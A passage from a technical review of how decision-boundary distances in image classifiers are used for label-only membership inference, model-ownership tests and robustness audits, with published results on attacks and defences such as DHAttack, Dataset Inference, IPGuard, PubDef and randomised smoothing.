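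On three CIFAR-10 networks, DHAttack achieved a TPR of 1.56% to 2.93% at an FPR of 0.1%, using 30 to 50 queries per image. The best of five earlier attacks reached 0.34%. DHAttack also makes 20,000 queries in advance to label the substitutes' training data. Omitting these queries lowered the TPR on VGG-16 only from 1.56% to 1.38%. Comparing the target with a single substitute lowered the TPR to 0.32%, which shows how much a distance can depend on the randomness of one training run.

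Li and colleagues also tested DHAttack when the attacker knows less. With substitutes trained on different data, the TPR on VGG-16 fell to 0.86%, still above the earlier attacks. Substitutes with different architectures usually reduced the TPR too, but it stayed above 1%. On two non-image datasets, DHAttack was barely better than older methods, with a TPR of 0.34% against 0.21% on shopping records and 0.33% against 0.32% on news articles. The attack also depends on overfitting. On MobileNetV2, increasing the target's training set from 10,000 to 30,000 images roughly halved the gap between training and test accuracy and reduced the TPR from 4.00% to 0.96%.

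These results do not show whether DHAttack surpasses OSLO, because Li and colleagues did not include OSLO in their comparison and used different networks and smaller training sets. A brief literature search in October 2026 found no independent reproduction of OSLO's figures. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) uses a relative distance score inspired by DHAttack as a label-only baseline. Research has also moved to language models, for which *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes several label-only methods that compare the meaning of generated text instead of measuring a distance to a boundary.

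Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *LoMime*, use a substitute in a different way. They train it on the target's labels and then measure every distance on the substitute, with no further queries. Their text says that members have the smaller distances, contrary to the other studies, which may be a slip. On three tabular datasets, the substitute revealed membership almost as well as the target did:

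| Dataset | Queries | Fidelity | AUC, substitute | AUC, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 100,000 | 91.3% | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Purchase | 1,000,000 | 96.2% | 0.865 | 0.873 |
| Texas Hospital | 1,000,000 | 88.6% | 0.811 | 0.842 |

Choquette-Choo and colleagues' direct attack on such data, at 10,000 queries per record, would need a million queries for 100 records. But the substitute remained clearly worse than the target at low false-positive rates on the Texas data, a gap that AUC can obscure because it averages over all false-positive rates. The substitute's attack accuracy on the Texas data was 76.6%, while the target's training and test accuracy imply that flagging every correctly classified record as a training-set member would already give about 74%.

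OSLO's substitute must respond to an image as a model that wasn't trained on it would, while LoMime's must reproduce the target's response, including any extra boundary distance that comes from training on the record. A substitute that copies the target too closely could therefore be a worse baseline for OSLO.

### Defences

Hiding or distorting the probabilities does not stop these attacks. The MemGuard defence adds noise to the probabilities without changing the predicted class. On one of Li and Zhang's CIFAR-10 networks, it reduced the AUC of a probability-based attack from 0.87 to 0.52, but the AUC of their boundary attack stayed at 0.87. OSLO also works against MemGuard because it uses only the predicted class.

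LDL, a defence for models that return only labels, averages the target's probabilities over random points around each input and returns the class with the highest average. This blurs the boundary that an attacker can measure. On VGG-16, LDL reduced DHAttack's TPR at 0.1% FPR from 1.56% to 0.54%. DHAttack's coarse steps probably make it less sensitive to the blurring than a search for the exact boundary would be.

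Reducing overfitting addresses the cause of membership leakage. Oksuz and colleagues tested an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, on the Location data. The strongest penalty reduced the AUC of a direct attack from 0.892 to 0.831 and raised test accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6%. On CIFAR-10, however, Peng and colleagues found that L1 and L2 penalties, dropout and similar methods stopped OSLO only at strengths that reduced accuracy. In Choquette-Choo and colleagues' tests, augmenting the training data with shifted copies of images raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7%, but it also made members easier to detect by checking whether the model classified those copies correctly.

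Only differential privacy gives a guarantee. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits each training example's influence on the weights and adds noise to the gradients. Its guarantee has two parameters, $\varepsilon$ and a very small $\delta$. Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$, apart from an extra $\delta$. Since flagging the record is one such outcome, every attack must satisfy

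$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is at most about 0.27%. The limit rises to about 40% with $\varepsilon=6$ and is above 100% by $\varepsilon=7$, so it no longer restricts the TPR.

Li and colleagues tested DP-SGD on VGG-16, which had a test accuracy of 75.6% without it. At $\varepsilon=6$, DHAttack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was only 0.12%, but test accuracy fell to 37.7%. With much less noise, $\varepsilon$ was 1,523, which is far too large for a meaningful privacy guarantee, but the TPR still fell to 0.20% and test accuracy was 58.1%. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found the best compromise by training a network on public data and then adapting it to the private data with differential privacy, which reduced accuracy only slightly.

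## Ownership tests and robustness audits

A company that suspects a competitor of copying its classifier can measure how far its own training images lie from the decision boundary of the competitor's model. These distances may reveal little about any one image, but they can be convincing when pooled over many. The company can only query the suspect model, so that model is the target and the company's own model is the substitute. A buyer auditing a product's robustness also lacks the model's weights, but wants to know how close the nearest boundary is.

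### Dataset Inference

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) starts from the idea that every stolen copy of a model contains information from the original's training set. This should hold whether the thief took the weights, took the data or trained a new model on the original's answers.

1. The owner takes private images from the training set and public images that the model never saw, and measures a set of distances for each image on their own model.
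2. The owner trains a regressor, a small network that learns to give low scores to the distances of private images and high scores to those of public ones.
3. The owner measures the same kinds of distance on the suspect model, for a few private images and equally many public ones, and scores them with the regressor.
4. A one-sided t-test checks whether the private images have the lower mean score. If the p-value is below a level chosen in advance, the owner declares the model stolen. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

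Each CIFAR-10 image has 30 distances. If a court gives the owner access to the suspect's weights, the owner can use gradient descent to search for the smallest perturbation that leads to each of the ten classes, in three norms. With label-only access, the owner uses the Blind Walk, which takes equal steps in a random direction until the label changes and records the distance covered. Ten directions from each of three noise distributions give 30 distances, using fewer than 300 queries per image. Because the directions are random, none of these distances is likely to be near the boundary distance.

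The Blind Walk separated the two groups of images more clearly than the gradient search did for all six kinds of copy on CIFAR-10 and for three of the six on CIFAR-100. Maini and colleagues suggest that gradient searches have numerical problems, and that random directions capture the typical distance rather than the worst case. An ownership test may therefore not need the boundary distance.

A linear classifier illustrates why pooling records helps. Suppose each input contains $D$ values of pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Training adds each example's noise to the weights, with a sign given by its class. When the classifier is later run on that example, the noise is multiplied by itself, which raises the margin by $D\sigma^2$ on average. With 50,000 training examples, the noise from the other examples is much larger than this increase, so a guess about whether a single record was used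 in training is barely better than chance. Averaging over many records makes the increase detectable.

These are the Blind Walk results with only ten private images. The difference is the public images' mean score minus the private images' mean score, and the p-values are given as orders of magnitude.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10, difference | CIFAR-10, p-value | CIFAR-100, difference | CIFAR-100, p-value |
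|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's own model | 1.82 | $10^{-42}$ | 1.97 | $10^{-44}$ |
| Fine-tuned copy | 1.84 | $10^{-27}$ | 1.42 | $10^{-10}$ |
| Other architecture, stolen data | 1.40 | $10^{-10}$ | 1.47 | $10^{-14}$ |
| Trained on the owner's scores | 1.05 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.18 | $10^{-1}$ |
| Trained on the owner's labels | 1.01 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.11 | $10^{-1}$ |
| Independent model | −0.40 | 0.68 | −1.79 | 1 |

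On CIFAR-100, ten images were too few to detect a copy trained on the owner's answers. Fewer than 50 were enough to detect most kinds of copy at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. Using fewer images is better because each query reveals a private image to the suspected thief.

### False alarms and missed copies

*On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that the independent model in the last row of that table had been trained on the same public images that the test uses for comparison. Memorising those images would move them away from the model's boundary and push the difference below zero, which could hide a false alarm.

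They repeated the test with a fairer control. They split the CIFAR-10 training set at random, trained the owner's model on one half and an independent model on the other, and kept the test images as the public set. With ten private images, the difference was 1.62 for the owner's model and 1.14 for the independent one, with a p-value around $10^{-8}$, so the test gave a confident false positive for the independent model. On CIFAR-100 the independent model's difference was only 0.32, but the p-value was still around 0.01. Revealing more private images strengthened the false positive, and neither a larger regressor nor more varied public data removed it.

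Szyller and colleagues' explanation, that models trained on data from the same distribution have similar margins, seems incomplete. The independent model had seen neither the private images nor the public ones, so if both sets came from one distribution, it should on average have placed them equally far from its boundary. Some systematic difference between the two sets, or in how the test measured them, seems to have contributed. Owners could rule out a systematic difference between the sets by setting aside the public images at random from the same pool as the training images.

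Their theoretical argument is weaker than the experiment. For the linear classifier, they calculate that a rule with a fixed threshold, applied to $k$ of the $m$ private examples, flags an independent model with probability

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $D=900$, $m=50{,}000$ and $k=10$, this is 44%. Maini and colleagues' proof of near-certain success corresponds to revealing the whole training set, $k=m$. But the actual procedure uses a t-test rather than this threshold, and in the linear setting a t-test would usually return "inconclusive" when ten examples carry so little information.

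A thief can also escape detection. Szyller and colleagues trained a copy on the stolen dataset with the owner's architecture, but used adversarial training with an L-infinity limit of 10/255. The difference fell from 1.59 to 0.12 on CIFAR-10, with a p-value of 0.15, and longer walks did not help. Adversarial training also reduced the copy's accuracy, from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100.

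### Fingerprints near the boundary

Other ownership tests compare labels at specially chosen points. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, look for points just past the owner's boundary, on the theory that a copy will label them the same way and an independent model will not. Starting from an image that the owner's model assigns to class $i$, they choose another class $j$ and minimise

$$\max(z_i-z_j+k,\,0)+\max\Big(\max_{t\neq i,j}z_t-z_i,\,0\Big),$$

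where the $z$ are logits. The objective reaches zero when class $j$ leads class $i$ by at least $k$ and no third class is ahead of $i$. The parameter $k$ does the same job as $\kappa$ in Carlini and Wagner's search. If it is too small, slight changes to a copied model alter the labels, and if it is too large, independent models start to agree as well.

The search is fast because it does not try to keep the change small. Producing 100 points for a CIFAR-10 network took 38 seconds, compared with more than five hours using Carlini and Wagner's method. The owner then queries the suspect model with the 100 points and counts the matching labels. Cao and colleagues made 15 modified copies of the CIFAR-10 network by fine-tuning, partly retraining or pruning it, and these matched on 71% to 100% of the points. None of 80 independent models, including 50 with the same architecture but different initial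 weights, matched on more than 9%.

That last result is also relevant to boundary distance. Networks that differed only in their random start almost never crossed into the same class at these points, although their test accuracies were nearly identical. This result doesn't show that their boundaries were further away in every direction, because the test counts only one particular wrong class.

*Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) tested IPGuard on copies trained from scratch on the answers of the owner's model, which Cao and colleagues had not done. The fingerprint failed, because these copies matched the owner's model on 17.6% of IPGuard's points, barely more than the 16.3% for independent models. A substitute trained on a target's labels evidently need not reproduce the fine detail of the target's boundary, so distances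 measured on the substitute may be inaccurate for the target.

Lukas and colleagues therefore search for perturbed images that transfer to copies but not to independent models, and call them conferrable. If $S$ is a set of copies, $R$ a set of independent models, and $\mathrm{Transfer}$ the share of a set that assigns the image to the intended wrong class, the score is

$$\mathrm{Transfer}(S)\,\big(1-\mathrm{Transfer}(R)\big).$$

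The owner trains 18 models of each kind, looks for perturbations with a high score on them, and keeps those that reach 0.95. On models outside the search, the scores were much lower:

| Limit on the perturbation | Copies that match | Independent models that match | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85% | 42% | 0.49 |
| 0.15 | 98% | 75% | 0.24 |

Larger perturbations transferred to nearly every model, as in the experiments on ordinary transfer, so only small ones can distinguish a copy from an independent model. The difference between 85% and 42% suggests that training on a model's answers reproduces some of its weaknesses. But the search selected these perturbations because they distinguish copies from independent models, so they are weak evidence of the smallest perturbation that would change a typical image's classification.

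With 100 such images, the test separated ten retrained copies perfectly from independent models (AUC 1.0, against 0.63 for IPGuard), though ten copies are a small sample on which to base an accusation. The test also failed to detect two kinds of copying. After adversarial training from scratch, only 15% of the labels matched at a limit of 0.025, below the 75% needed to call a model a copy. The test also missed copying that adapted a network trained on different images to CIFAR-10 with the owner's labels.

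### What an audit by substitute can establish

An owner needs the copy and the original to respond alike. A robustness auditor would like a measurement that is valid even if the substitute is poor. Transferred perturbations provide one, but only as an upper bound. As with the transfer distance, the target's boundary distance is at most the size of any perturbation that flips its prediction.

A failed transfer gives no lower bound on the target's boundary distance. In the earlier example of two-pixel images whose boundaries ran at right angles, the transfer distance was infinite although the target's boundary was only 0.5 away. If an auditor tests 1,000 randomly chosen images that the target classifies correctly, and transferred perturbations no larger than 0.5 flip 300 of them, then, apart from sampling error, at least 30% of such images have a boundary distance of 0.5 or less. But the other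 700 might all have a distance of 0.01. This kind of audit can therefore show that a product fails a robustness requirement, but it cannot show that the product meets one.

If the developer has trained the product to resist the perturbations that auditors are likely to use, the gap between the two distances can be extremely large.

### Training against public substitutes

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) aims to stop attackers who compute perturbations on downloaded public models and cannot send many queries. In each training step, the network learns from ordinary images and from images with perturbations computed on a public substitute model. The CIFAR-10 version uses four substitutes: one trained normally, one adversarially trained in L-infinity, one adversarially trained in L2, and one trained to withstand image corruption. The perturbations do not depend on the network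 being trained, so the developer can compute them once in advance.

Sitawarin and colleagues then attacked the resulting model with every pairing of 24 public models and 11 attack methods, 264 attacks in all. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The transfer column shows accuracy under the most damaging of these attacks, and the last two columns show accuracy under the Square attack, a random search that uses the target's scores.

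| Target | No attack | Transfer | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 68.8% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 55.2% | 8.8% |

A standard gradient attack with full access to the weights reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%, so almost every image still lies close to PubDef's boundary. Training moved the boundary farther away in the directions of the substitutes' perturbations but left it nearby in other directions. As a result, the transfer distance rose far more than the boundary distance did. An auditor who relied on transfer alone would rank PubDef above the adversarially trained network, but 1,000 queries per image would reverse that order.

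The 88.6% somewhat overstates the defence's robustness, because it is the accuracy under one attack applied to all images. An auditor can try all 264 attacks on each image and count the image as vulnerable if any of them works.

On CIFAR-100, PubDef kept 50.8% accuracy under the worst transfer attack, compared with 32.8% for adversarial training. On ImageNet, the accuracies were about 63% and 36%. Without an attack, PubDef's accuracy was 76.2% on CIFAR-100 and 78.6% on ImageNet, only 2 to 5 percentage points below an undefended network's.

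Models trained on three or four of the 264 attacks resisted most of the others. The worst of the other attacks lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points more than the training attacks did on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferable perturbations occupy relatively few directions. Perturbations from different adversarially trained models of the same kind had an average cosine of 0.23 or 0.24, more than ten times the value for random directions in a CIFAR-10 image. Twenty-four public substitutes therefore give an auditor far fewer than 24 independent tests. Attacking four of them at once left accuracy at 91.7%, no better than attacking the best single one.

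Variety in training methods matters more than the number of models. Accuracy under transfer attacks fell by 28.5 points when Sitawarin and colleagues left the L2-trained substitute out of the defence, and by 31.7 points when they left out the corruption-resistant one. An auditor might do better still with a private substitute trained on the target's own labels. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough money and data could get past the defence this way.

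### Ensembles trained to disagree

A developer can also combine several networks and train them so that a perturbation that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. *TRS* (Yang et al., 2021) shows that the obvious method, penalising gradient alignment between the networks, is not enough.

For example, suppose the target's boundary runs along a horizontal line with teeth 0.01 high and sides that slope at 45 degrees, and the substitute's boundary is its mirror image in that line. The boundaries are never more than 0.02 apart vertically, so an image 0.5 above the line is about 0.5 from both, and a perturbation straight down crosses both boundaries at nearly the same length. But wherever one boundary slopes up, the other slopes down, so if each model's log-margin follows the shape of its boundary, the two gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. The alignment is then zero, and the estimate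 $D(T,x)/A$ wrongly implies that the substitute's direction never reaches the target's boundary.

Such boundaries are possible because the gradient turns sharply at every tooth. If each network is also smooth, gradients that are perpendicular at one point stay nearly perpendicular nearby, so the boundaries must separate. Yang and colleagues' training method, TRS, therefore penalises both similarity between the networks' gradients and lack of smoothness in each network.

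The smoothness penalty may also move the boundary itself. *TRS* reports that ensembles trained this way resisted eight full-access attacks better than six other kinds of ensemble did. PubDef's accuracy, in contrast, fell to zero under full access.

Against public substitutes the advantage was less clear. Sitawarin and colleagues combined TRS with adversarial training and measured the worst transfer attack:

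| Target | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, transfer | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 39.1% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did slightly worse than a single adversarially trained network on one dataset and better on the other. Low transfer between an ensemble's own members does not guarantee low transfer from models outside it.

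### Certifying a smoothed version of the target

Queries can produce a genuine lower bound through randomised smoothing, but only for the smoothed classifier. This classifier returns the target's most common label over many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the target returns the winning label with probability at least $p>\tfrac12$, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

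$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the smoothed classifier's prediction. The proof makes no assumptions about the target's architecture, so labels alone are enough.

The auditor must estimate $p$ from a finite number of queries, which limits the radius they can certify, however far away the boundary is. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the auditor can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.993. With $\sigma=0.25$, the certified radius is then 0.62, and 100,000 unanimous answers would raise it to 0.95.

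The target's own boundary can be much closer than the smoothed classifier's certified radius. Suppose a slab of another class starts 0.01 from the image and is 0.01 thick, and the target is correct everywhere else. Noise with $\sigma=0.25$ moves the image into the slab only 1.6% of the time, so the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of about 0.54, even though the target's boundary is 0.01 away. The certificate applies to a buyer's predictions only if the buyer runs the smoothed classifier in place of the original, which takes many queries per prediction.

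Noise also makes an ordinary network less accurate. When Sitawarin and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to defend an otherwise undefended CIFAR-10 network against queries, its accuracy fell from 96.3% to 89.2%. If pixels run from 0 to 1, noise of that size certifies a radius of at most 0.08, even with 100,000 unanimous answers. That is about a fifth of the mean boundary distance that Crawford and colleagues measured for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. A certificate is therefore usually useful only if the developer trained the target on noisy images, which an outside auditor cannot arrange.
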